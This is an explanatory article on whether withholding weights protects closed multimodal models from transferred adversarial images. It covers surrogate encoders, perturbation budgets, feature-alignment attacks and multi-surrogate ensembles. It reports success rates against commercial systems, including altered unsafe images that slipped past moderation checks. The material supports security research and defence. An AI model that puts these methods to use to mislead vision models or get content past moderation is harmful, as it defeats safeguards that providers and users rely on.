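# Does keeping a multimodal model closed protect it against transferred adversarial examples?

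## How multimodal models read images and what closed providers withhold

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Research papers call it an MLLM, a VLM or an LVLM. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Users can ask them what is in a photograph, what a chart shows, or whether a picture breaks a website's rules. Like older image-recognition systems, these models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

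An attacker normally needs a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, to compute such a change. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that the companies withhold the weights and offer access only as a service. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on an open-weight model and sends the altered image to a closed one, hoping that it misleads that model too. The question is whether withholding the weights makes transfer attacks fail more often against closed models than against open-weight ones.

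Keeping a model closed does not always protect it against transferred adversarial examples. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three publicly available models to alter a single image, then sent it to six commercial systems that they had not queried while computing the change. The image kept its overall appearance, but all six systems gave answers that fitted a market scene, the content of a different picture the researchers had chosen beforehand. This happened both when the prompt asked for a description and when it asked a question about the image.

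### From image to answer

Most multimodal models turn an image into an answer in four steps. First, in preprocessing, the service shrinks any image that exceeds its size limit, sometimes adds a blank margin, and divides the result into small squares called patches. Second, a neural network called a vision encoder converts the patches into vectors (lists of numbers). Usually each patch has a vector that holds local detail, and often one more vector summarises the whole image. Third, a connector translates the vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of connectors from open models, a small neural network in LLaVA and a more elaborate module called the Q-Former in BLIP-2. Finally, the language model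 writes the answer from the translated vectors and the user's text.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write everything after preprocessing as one formula:

y = L(M(f(I)), T)

Here I is the image, T the user's text, f the vision encoder, M the connector, L the language model and y the answer. The language model receives M(f(I)), not the pixels. If an altered photograph of a dog produces the vectors of a market, the language model has little evidence that the photograph shows anything else. This may be why extra reasoning does not correct the answer. Nie and colleagues varied how long GPT-5.5 reasoned before replying, and their attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with a high setting.

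Not every model has all four parts. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open-weight models from Google in which the 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder. According to the model card *Gemma 4 31B*, that version passes raw patches through a lightweight linear layer into the language model. An outsider who knows only that a model accepts images therefore cannot be certain that it has a separate encoder.

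### CLIP and its relatives

Training a good vision encoder takes a very large number of images, and many developers start from one that already exists. A common choice is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. During training the two encoders process batches of images with their captions. The training raises the similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own caption, and lowers the similarity between that image and the other captions in the batch. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

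cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After enough training, the vector for a photograph of a dog lies close to the vectors for the words "a dog" and for other photographs of dogs.

CLIP is convenient for building multimodal models because its weights are public and its image vectors already line up with language, so the connector has less to do. The same is true of related models, such as Google's SigLIP, which uses a different training formula, and the versions of CLIP that other groups trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images.

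CLIP is convenient for attackers too. Nie and colleagues compared seven transfer attacks from 2025 and 2026, and all seven used the same small CLIP model, in most cases alongside others. When a victim model's encoder is CLIP or a close relative, the attacker has in effect downloaded part of the victim model. Nobody outside the companies knows how often closed models use such an encoder, and much of the disagreement about secrecy is about how much an attack depends on this match.

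### Budgets, gradients and surrogates

An image file normally stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget is the most that any of these numbers may change. Under a budget of 16/255, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136, a shift of about 6% of the full range in either direction. The budget restricts how far each pixel moves and places no limit on how many pixels move, so an attacker is free to alter all of them. In symbols, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, subject to

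‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the left side is the largest change to any single value and ε is the budget.

Budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 are both common, and the choice substantially affects success rates. With the attack by Nie and colleagues, average success against six commercial models was 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. A success rate quoted without its budget is therefore hard to interpret. Papers tend to call all of these changes imperceptible, which seems a little generous at 16/255, where the perturbation can show up as a faint texture on smooth areas such as sky.

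Random noise within the budget rarely has much effect, so the attacker uses gradients to find a particular pattern. For each pixel value, a gradient gives how much a score would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. The score could be CLIP's measure of the similarity between the altered image and a picture of a market. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that moves the score as intended, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. Each change is tiny, but their effects add up because they all move the score in the same direction.

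An attacker needs a model's weights to calculate its gradients, and having them is called white-box access. A closed model allows only black-box access, which means an attacker can send inputs and receive outputs. Attackers then have two broad strategies. In a query-based attack, they send the closed model many variants of an image and learn from its replies. In a transfer attack, they avoid those queries by calculating gradients on a surrogate model, an open model that stands in for the victim model. Zhang and colleagues assume a very weak attacker, who sends no queries in advance and doesn't know the victim's architecture, weights, vision encoder or output probabilities.

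An attacker can calculate gradients through a complete multimodal model, from image to answer, but this takes a lot of computation and tends to produce a change to the image that works only on that model. Many recent attacks instead use a vision encoder alone as the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting change must disturb the output of the victim's encoder, which may have a different patch size or different training data from the surrogate's. The disturbance must also pass through the victim's connector and language model and alter the answer.

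An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model reports the content of a target image, such as the market scene above. Jia and colleagues consider targeted attacks particularly difficult to transfer because the perturbation has to convey the same meaning to models built quite differently, not just confuse them. Researchers summarise results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that count as successes under a stated rule. The rule is simple for an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels. A multimodal model answers in free text, so researchers have to decide how close to "a market" an answer must come, and the standard varies between papers.

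Researchers found transfer in image classifiers before they studied it in multimodal models. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that adversarial images computed for one classifier often misled others, including classifiers trained on different data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that this happens because separately trained networks learn similar functions. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large classifiers, while targeted ones seldom did unless the attacker computed them on several models at once.

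*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) applied the same approach to multimodal models. The researchers computed targeted adversarial images on CLIP and on BLIP, another public image-and-text model, and transferred them to LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and three other open models. They treated these five models as black boxes, although the weights were available, and found that querying the attacked model as well made the attacks succeed more often.

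### Misreading attacks and image jailbreaks

All the attacks described so far are misreading attacks, which make the victim model describe an image wrongly, either in any way or as if it were a target image the attacker chose. In an image jailbreak, the attacker instead optimises an image so that the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt "designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance".

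A single answer for misreading attacks and image jailbreaks would be misleading. A misreading attack only has to make the encoder deliver the wrong content, and the language model can then work exactly as its developer intended. An image jailbreak has to overcome the language model's safety training, which differs from one model to the next. Misreading attacks transfer to leading closed models, while optimised image jailbreaks have often failed to transfer even between open-weight models, where secrecy cannot explain the failure.

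Some misreading attacks affect safety and are easy to confuse with jailbreaks. Nie and colleagues asked models to judge whether images showed illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. Altering the unsafe images cut GPT-5.5's average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. In one case a model mistook a violent image for a decorated kitchen and passed it. These attacks were not jailbreaks, because the models applied the moderation rule to a scene that was not in the picture rather than agreeing to something they should have refused.

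Published safety tests do not necessarily measure how often a model misreads images. The vision section of the GPT-6 Astra system card, for example, reports how safely the model responds to disallowed requests that combine text and images. A model could score well on that measure and still misread images at a high rate.

### What a provider can hide

Secrecy, which the literature also calls opacity or obscurity, can extend to nearly every part of the pipeline. An attacker who lacks the weights cannot compute the model's gradients, and one who doesn't know the architecture or the vision encoder has to guess which surrogate resembles the victim. Knowing how the provider resizes and tiles images would help an attacker account for preprocessing, which can weaken a finely tuned perturbation because shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels. Access to the training data would help an attacker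 build a similar model. A provider may also run filters that examine images or answers separately from the model.

Other information is difficult to hide. Users see the model's answers, and providers publish a good deal about preprocessing because their customers need it. Customers want to know what an image will cost. Developers whose software clicks on buttons in a screenshot need to know how the service resized it, or the clicks will land in the wrong place.

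OpenAI documents in some detail how GPT-6 Astra, its flagship release of September 2026, processes images. The service covers an image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and charges 1.2 tokens per patch (a token is the unit providers use to measure and bill a language model's input). At the "high" detail setting, it shrinks any image that needs more than 2,500 patches, so a 2048 by 2048 pixel image becomes 1600 by 1600. At the default setting, it resizes only enormous images. For older models such as GPT-4o, the service scales the image so that its shorter side is at most 768 pixels, then charges by the 512-pixel tile.

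Anthropic publishes more detail. Its *Vision* guide gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels and the size limits for each generation of models. *Coordinates and bounding boxes* provides code that calculates the exact dimensions to which the service will shrink any image, and explains that the service then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels. A developer can also instruct the service to reject an oversized image instead of resizing it. The code does not specify the interpolation method that Anthropic's servers use to blend the pixels.

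Google publishes the least of the three on this point. Google's *Media resolution* page lists approximate token counts for Gemini 4 and Gemini 3, from 280 for an image at low resolution to 2,240 at the highest, without a rule for how pixels become tokens. The three sets of documentation give these figures at default settings:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude 4.7 and later | Gemini 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
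| Patch size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 28 × 28 | not given |
| Tokens for a 1000 × 1000 image | 1,229 | 1,296 | about 1,120 |
| Tokens for a 3840 × 2160 image | 9,792 | 4,784 | about 1,120 |
| Size of the 3840 × 2160 image after resizing | unchanged | 2576 × 1449 | not given |
| Vision encoder | not named | not named | not named |

The last row matters most for transfer. These guides don't give the name, size or origin of a vision encoder, or make clear whether the models have a separate one. A patch size narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the encoder, because a developer can merge several small patches into one token before billing for it. Google describes Gemini in its *Image understanding* guide as "built to be multimodal from the ground up". That is weak evidence against a borrowed encoder, because El Abd and colleagues similarly call Gemma 4 "natively multimodal", and most Gemma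 4 models have a vision encoder.

The providers acknowledge some of their filters. Anthropic states that Claude does not process explicit images that violate its usage policy. OpenAI blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. It also says that classifiers make jailbreaks harder in its live products than in its tests of the model alone. An outsider who sends an altered image and gets a refusal may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

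The companies describe their training data in broad terms. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than one billion training images from public material, partnerships and synthetic images. It confirms the use of public image-text datasets, but the only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a source of text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

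Open-weight developers can disclose as little about their training data as closed providers do. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for a version of Gemma 4 26B lists both the amount of image training data and the method of collecting it as "Undisclosed". Anyone can download that model and calculate its gradients, but nobody outside Google could retrace how it learned to process images. Comparing closed and open-weight models therefore mainly tests the effect of hiding the weights and architecture, and provides much less evidence about the effect of hiding the training data.

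Labels in the literature can make even that comparison unclear. Nie and colleagues classify ten victim models as "frontier commercial", but these include Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5, which the same paper elsewhere lists as open-weight, so an average over all ten is not a success rate against closed models.

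## The case that secrecy makes closed models harder to attack

The case for secrecy is that a surrogate model is a poor substitute for the victim's own weights, and a worse one the less the two models have in common. If a provider does not name its vision encoder, the attacker has little basis for choosing a similar surrogate.

### What the weights are worth to an attacker

An attacker with full access to a model can control it far more precisely than one using a transfer attack. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) used the weights of the open model LLaVA to attack it. They altered photographs to make the model ignore the picture and answer with a fixed sentence, such as "Please Reset Your Password". They tried three sentences on 25 photographs each, and the attack worked every time with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Transfer attacks commonly use four or eight times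 that budget for a less exact result, such as a description that loosely fits a target image. Withholding the weights prevents an attacker from gaining this kind of control directly.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well an attack on one multimodal model transfers to others. They ran an existing untargeted attack, which calculates gradients through the complete model, on BLIP-2 at 8/255. A separate model judged whether each caption could reasonably describe the original photograph. The attack succeeded 84.4% of the time on BLIP-2. The same images misled LLaVA 28.4% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL 26.8%, Kimi-VL 23.2% and InternVL3 23.0%. OpenFlamingo, an older model, was misled 59.4% of the time. These rates include errors that models also make on unaltered photographs, so the transferred attack was probably somewhat less effective than the figures imply.

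All six models are open-weight, so an attacker could have downloaded any of them and attacked it directly. Against a closed model, the attacker has only the weaker option of transferring adversarial examples from another model.

Attack researchers often cite differences between models to explain why transfer fails. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a perturbation easily becomes tied to fine details that only the surrogate responds to. They consider the problem worse for commercial models, whose architectures "differ substantially from those of the surrogate models". Zhang and colleagues similarly blame a "larger surrogate-victim gap" for weak results on commercial systems. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group could measure the gap because the companies have not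 disclosed the architectures.

### Experiments that swap the encoder

Hiding the victim's encoder can help only if some surrogates work worse than others. Zhang and colleagues computed attacks on four public encoders and tested them on LLaVA, whose own encoder is the large CLIP model ViT-L/14. Their attack succeeded 55.4% of the time when they computed it on that same encoder, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions. Three older attacks also did best with the matching encoder and worst with DINOv2. The victim and the budget stayed the same throughout, so an attacker who chose the wrong surrogate could lose almost two thirds of the successes.

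Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They built four versions of LLaVA from the same language model, Vicuna-7B, each with a different vision encoder. One used CLIP, and another used FARE, a version of CLIP trained further to resist adversarial images. The other two used AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two sizes of a separately developed encoder that was also trained to resist attacks. The researchers computed an attack on each version with full access to its weights, then tested the altered photographs on all four.

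They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches the ones people wrote for the same photograph. A higher score is better. These are the scores at a budget of 8/255, rounded to whole numbers:

| Encoder of the attacked surrogate | Victim with CLIP | Victim with FARE | Victim with AdvXL-H | Victim with AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126 | 118 | 108 | 110 |
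| CLIP | 2 | 114 | 108 | 110 |
| FARE | 45 | 19 | 105 | 105 |
| AdvXL-H | 112 | 97 | 44 | 95 |
| AdvXL-G | 114 | 100 | 93 | 47 |

When the surrogate and victim were the same, the attack cut the score by 58% to 98%. Attacks computed on FARE also cut CLIP's score by almost two thirds. No other combination cut a score by more than 18%.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder largely determines how well attacks transfer, and that sharing a language model does little to help the attacker. The scores support this, since most transferred attacks had little effect even though all four versions began with the same language model, which was then fine-tuned separately for each.

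They also conclude that transfer is high within a family of encoders and limited across families, as Malik and colleagues had already reported in 2025, but the scores support this less well. FARE is derived directly from CLIP, yet attacks computed on CLIP barely affected it. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G belong to one family, and attacks computed on either one cut the other's score by about 14%, less than the 18% cut that attacks computed on AdvXL-H caused in FARE's score. Using the exact encoder clearly helps the attacker a great deal, but using another from the same family helps much less consistently.

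Three of the four encoders were trained to resist attacks, which makes the results harder to interpret. An attack computed on CLIP may have failed on AdvXL-H because the encoders are different or because AdvXL-H is hard to fool. The results with CLIP as the victim are more informative, since CLIP had no such training and its score collapses when an attacker has its weights. But it kept 88% of its score against the attack computed on AdvXL-H and 90% against the one computed on AdvXL-G. Similarly, CLIP's accuracy on questions about images fell from 75.7% to 32.8% under an attack computed on CLIP, but only to 73.5% and 70.9% under attacks computed on the AdvXL encoders.

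This is good evidence that a mismatch protects even a fragile model, though it probably overstates the protection. The researchers optimised each attack to defeat one model and did not try to make it transfer, whereas an attacker targeting a closed model would.

### Changing the encoder's output and changing the answer

Zhang and colleagues define precisely what a transfer attack has to achieve. Call the surrogate's encoder f_S, and the victim's encoder, connector and language model f_V, M_V and L_V. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, within the budget, that moves f_S(I + δ) as far as possible from f_S(I). The attack succeeds if

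L_V(M_V(f_V(I + δ)), T) ≠ y

where I and T are the image and text, as before, and y is the correct answer. The attacker's calculation uses only f_S, and the result depends only on the victim's three parts.

The perturbation must therefore change the output of the victim's encoder, which Zhang and colleagues call cross-encoder transferability, and the changed output must alter the answer, which they call encoder-to-model transferability. If a perturbation changed the encoder's output 60% of the time, and the answer changed in half of those cases, the attack would succeed 30% of the time. Secrecy could lower either rate, because a provider hides the connector and the language model as well as the encoder.

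Their results suggest that the stages after the encoder affect how well an attack transfers. The researchers computed the attack on the CLIP encoder that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use, so their surrogate encoder was about as good as possible for each model. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on OpenFlamingo and 55.4% on LLaVA, although both models described unaltered photographs about equally well on the paper's similarity measure. The gap probably comes from how each model uses the encoder's output, but the two may also process images at different sizes.

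To find out why transfer fails, Zhang and colleagues mapped which patches of an image matter most to each model. For each pair of models, they took each model's top 20% of patches and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap was 0.156 between SigLIP and the large CLIP model, and 0.112 between LLaVA and the large CLIP model.

Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.111, because two random selections of 20% would share 4% of all patches and cover 36% between them. SigLIP and CLIP therefore agreed slightly more than chance would predict, and LLaVA and CLIP agreed no more than chance. The rank correlations across all patches were also low, at 0.157 for SigLIP and CLIP and 0.032 for LLaVA and CLIP, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

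The overlap between the patches that matter to the surrogate and those that matter to the victim is a poor guide to whether an attack transfers. Low overlap seems to support secrecy, since an attacker who concentrates on the surrogate's important patches will mostly miss the victim's. But the large CLIP encoder, which LLaVA contains, was the best of the four surrogates for attacking LLaVA even though their overlap was at chance level. The smaller CLIP model had almost the same overlap with LLaVA, at 0.109, and was a much worse surrogate.

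Some of the paper's example images give more direct evidence. The researchers altered photographs with older attacks and used a standard technique to show which regions an encoder linked to the caption. The attacks often shifted these regions away from the main object on the surrogate, but the shift largely disappeared on a different CLIP encoder, even though the two encoders are fairly similar. This is the result to expect if secrecy makes models harder to attack. However, there are only a few examples, and the researchers chose them to show the advantages of their own method.

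### Results on commercial models

The attacker's preparation made a large difference against commercial models. With one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of no more than 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini at every budget they tested, even 16/255. When they computed the attack on three CLIP encoders together and varied the image during the computation so that the perturbation would survive changes such as resizing, the rate rose to 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4, apparently at the paper's usual budget of 8/255. Three older attacks with the same preparation succeeded between 37% and 64% of the time.

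A defender of secrecy would expect the low rates, but the protection did not last once the attacker used several surrogates. The three additional surrogates were all CLIP models that anyone can download.

A separate case study, which used a single surrogate, is weak evidence about whether secrecy protects a model. Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays, asked GPT-4.1 to choose between four diagnoses, and reported a 61% success rate. They counted every wrong diagnosis as a success but did not report how often GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed the unaltered X-rays, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with the attack.

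### Hidden training data and preprocessing

Hidden training data could also make a surrogate less useful. An encoder learns which visual features to use from its training images, so one trained on private images might respond to different features from any public encoder. Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of training data separately from that of architecture.

Their surrogate experiment hints that architecture may matter more. OpenAI trained its large and small CLIP models on the same data. If the researchers used those versions, changing the architecture alone lowered the attacker's score by 18.8 percentage points. Moving from the small CLIP model to SigLIP, which Google trained on different data with a different formula, lowered it by only another 2.4 points. One of the older attacks did slightly better with SigLIP than with the small CLIP model.

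This is weak evidence because several things changed at once. FARE also shows that further training can block an attack without any change in architecture, but that training was designed to resist attacks, and ordinary training on private data might have no such effect. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment, which would be to train the same architecture twice on different images and then use one copy to attack the other.

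Hidden preprocessing could protect a model more directly, by altering the perturbation before it reaches the encoder. In the closest test, Malik and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker the weights of the ordinary CLIP version of LLaVA but added random noise to each image before the model processed it. The attack reduced the model's performance almost to zero without the noise. Adding the noise restored performance to about the level of models trained to resist attacks.

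The encoder's output helps explain the recovery. As the researchers added more noise, the cosine similarity between the vectors for the altered and original images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise disrupted the optimised perturbation much more than the picture. The noise still helped when the attacker knew about it and optimised the perturbation over many noisy versions of the image. The researchers do not claim that it would stop an attacker who knew the whole system and adapted to the defence.

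A transformation that the attacker cannot predict can therefore make an attack fail, even when the attacker has the model's weights. But the attacker in this experiment did not know the random pattern, which changed with every image. That is much harder to work around than a secret resizing rule that stays the same. Commercial services resize images by fixed rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of theirs. Malik and colleagues did not test whether hiding such a rule would help.

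Zhang and colleagues varied the images and added surrogates at the same time, so their results on commercial models do not show how much of the improvement came from coping with unknown preprocessing.

### A different model and a secret one

The encoder experiments show that differences between models protect the victim, but they don't directly show that secrecy does. The victims were open models, and anyone can look up which encoder LLaVA uses. An attacker who tries DINOv2 and fails has chosen the wrong surrogate. Secrecy adds protection only when it prevents the attacker from finding a better one.

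Suppose a provider uses a public encoder but does not say which one. Secrecy then lowers an attacker's success rate by forcing them to guess. In the LLaVA results, an attacker who knew the encoder would choose the large CLIP model and succeed 55.4% of the time, while one who picked one of the four encoders at random would succeed 36.5% of the time on average. By this rough estimate, secrecy would lower the success rate by about 19 percentage points.

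Real attackers do not choose at random. The large CLIP model is a natural first guess, and an attacker who started with it in this example would lose nothing. Attackers can also compute one perturbation on several likely encoders, as Zhang and colleagues did for GPT-4o.

Secrecy can do more for a provider that has trained its own encoder. In a 2026 experiment by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with the AdvXL-H encoder kept its full score of 108 against an attack computed on CLIP, but its score fell to 44 when the attacker had its weights. Publishing such a model's weights would give every attacker a perfect surrogate. The protection depends on the encoder being different from the attacker's and on the weights staying private, though part of it may come from AdvXL-H's training to resist attacks.

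A private encoder may protect a model less if the model also contains a public one. In 2025, Malik and colleagues built a version of LLaVA with both AdvXL-G and CLIP as encoders. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 18, compared with 93 for AdvXL-G alone and 12 for CLIP alone. The attacker had the weights of both encoders, so the experiment did not test secrecy, but it suggests that an attacker may need to defeat only the weaker encoder.

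The case for secrecy therefore depends on how much the encoders in closed models differ from the surrogates used to compute attacks. Wang and colleagues assume that commercial models differ substantially from the usual surrogates, and they may be right about the architectures. A provider could measure how much the differences matter by running transfer attacks on its own model, while outsiders have to infer it from success rates. An attack computed on three public CLIP models succeeded at least two thirds of the time against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, despite whatever differences exist.

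## The case that shared image features make secrecy a weak defence

The opposing view is that secrecy is a weak defence because developers train image encoders in similar ways. Many use captioned photographs from the web and test the result on similar tasks, so their encoders may respond to the same image features even if nobody designed them to be alike. A perturbation that makes a public encoder's output for a kitchen resemble its output for a market would then do much the same to a private encoder. On this view, secrecy makes some attacks fail, as the encoder experiments show, but the weakness is common to most models and remains when one provider hides its weights.

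### Secret keys and hidden gradients

Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on a secret design. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captured a full description of it, as long as the key remained secret. Kerckhoffs's principle makes practical sense because many people have to know a design, designs leak, and replacing one takes longer than changing a key.

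Model weights make a poor secret key, although the principle alone does not rule out treating them as one. A good key is random, so an attacker learns nothing about it by collecting other people's keys. Weights come from training, and two models trained on similar images for similar purposes may behave alike. An attacker who downloads CLIP may therefore be able to use it to craft images that sometimes fool the closed model, and the provider cannot replace the key without training a new model. Experiments are needed to measure how often such images work.

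Hiding a model's gradients has also proved a weak defence against adversarial examples. Some defences put a cleaning step with no usable gradient in front of an image classifier. Others transformed each image at random or passed it through so many rounds of computation that the gradient became useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially.

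The attackers approximated the gradients they could not calculate. A cleaning step returns almost the same image it receives, so an attacker can run it normally but treat it as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is inexact but points in roughly the right direction, which was enough over many steps. Four of the seven defences, tested without any other protection, ended with 0% accuracy. Adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial images, does not hide gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on small photographs at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

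Athalye and colleagues also list it as a warning sign when black-box attacks work better than attacks using the model's own gradients. In that case the model is still vulnerable, and another model's gradients are a better guide to the weakness. This applies to closed models only by analogy, because these attackers had the weights and had to approximate just one difficult step, while someone attacking a closed model has to approximate the whole model.

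### Why an attack needs aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how good the approximation has to be. Let ℓ_v(x) be the victim's loss on image x, a score that rises as the answer gets worse. Let g_v be the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, and g_s the same gradient for the surrogate. For a small perturbation δ,

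ℓ_v(x + δ) ≈ ℓ_v(x) + δ · g_v

The attacker does not know g_v. With a perturbation of length ε, the best available choice is a step along the surrogate's gradient, δ = ε g_s / ‖g_s‖. Substituting this gives

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε (g_s · g_v) / ‖g_s‖ = ε ‖g_v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the weights would step along g_v itself and raise the loss by ε‖g_v‖. The transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction cos θ of what full access would achieve.

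The victim's weights, architecture and training data affect this result only through ‖g_v‖ and cos θ. The length ‖g_v‖ measures how sensitive the victim is to changes in its input pixels, and a provider can reduce it only by changing the model. Secrecy can affect the result only by making it harder to find a surrogate with a high cos θ.

Length here means the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but most attacks on multimodal models instead limit the largest change to any pixel value. Under that limit, the attacker changes every value by the maximum allowed, up or down according to the sign of g_s. The fraction of the full-access effect is then the share of entries where g_s and g_v have the same sign minus the share where their signs differ, with each entry weighted by its absolute size in g_v. If the two gradients are unrelated, the shares roughly cancel and the fraction is close to zero.

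A low cosine can still be useful to an attacker. A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 150,000 colour values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.003. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 would be nearly forty times as effective as random noise of the same length.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on small classifiers that distinguished handwritten eights from nines. They trained the surrogates on different images than the victims were trained on, and never queried the victims. When a surrogate's gradients aligned more closely with the victim's, its perturbations were more similar to those computed with full access to the victim, and came closer to causing as many errors. Tests on software that detects malicious Android apps gave similar results.

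Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked almost as well. That weakens the case for hiding training data, because these attackers needed only similar data. Simpler surrogates also transferred better on average, because their gradients depended less on chance variation in training. Both results come from models far smaller than any current vision encoder. The linear approximation is also rough for larger perturbations, because the gradient changes as the image does.

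### What several surrogates add

A made-up example shows why attackers use more than one surrogate. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models, with a squared length of 1, and a part unique to that model, with a squared length of 9. The unique parts are at right angles to the common part and to each other, so each gradient has a squared length of 10. Only the common parts overlap, so the dot product of any two models' gradients is 1 and their cosine is 1/10, or 0.10.

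Now let the attacker average the gradients of n surrogates. The common part survives intact, while the peculiar parts point in different directions and partly cancel, which cuts their squared length from 9 to 9/n. The cosine with the victim's gradient becomes

cos θ = 1 / (√(1 + 9/n) × √10)

Four surrogates raise it to about 0.175. Adding more cannot raise it above 1/√10, or about 0.316, because no surrogate contains the part unique to the victim.

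Surrogates from one family help less. Suppose that 4 of the 9 units of squared length are common to all the attacker's surrogates, perhaps because all are CLIP models, but absent from the victim. Averaging cannot remove that part. The table compares the two cases, again with invented numbers:

| Surrogates averaged | Cosine, unrelated surrogates | Cosine, surrogates from one family |
|---|---|---|
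| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.229 | 0.135 |
| No limit | 0.316 | 0.141 |

An attack built on surrogates unrelated to the victim model raises the victim's loss by 0.32ε with one surrogate, 0.55ε with four and at most ε with any number. An attack built with the victim's own weights raises it by 3.16ε, so in this example secrecy prevents at least two thirds of the increase.

But the first three figures don't depend on the size of the victim's peculiar part. A very unusual model would have a lower cosine with every surrogate but be just as vulnerable to transfer, because it would still share the common part. To be less vulnerable, it would have to rely less on the common features. An attacker can also offset a low cosine with a larger perturbation, which may be one reason transfer attacks use budgets several times larger than attacks with full access need.

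Attack researchers describe real gradients in similar terms, although the parts of a real gradient do not come labelled. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) assume that a surrogate's gradient mixes a component that transfers with one specific to the surrogate. They cite earlier work that found the surrogate-specific component mostly in very fine pixel patterns, so their attack weakens those patterns before each step. If they are right, an attacker can remove some of that component without knowing anything about the target model.

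### How attacks search for shared features

Most recent attacks do not try to raise the loss of a complete model. They alter the image until surrogate encoders give it nearly the same vector as a target image. With K surrogates f_1 to f_K, an original image x and a target image x_t, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises

(1/K) Σ cos(f_k(x + δ), f_k(x_t)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the feature-alignment objective, which contains no prompt, connector or language model. The attacker could match a caption of the target image instead of the image, but matching the image transferred better in the 2023 work that introduced these attacks.

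A high score on this objective helps the attacker only if the perturbation also works on a model that the formula leaves out. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that, of the methods they compared, matching whole images brought the surrogates' vectors closest to the target but transferred worst. The perturbation had apparently come to depend on details of the surrogates.

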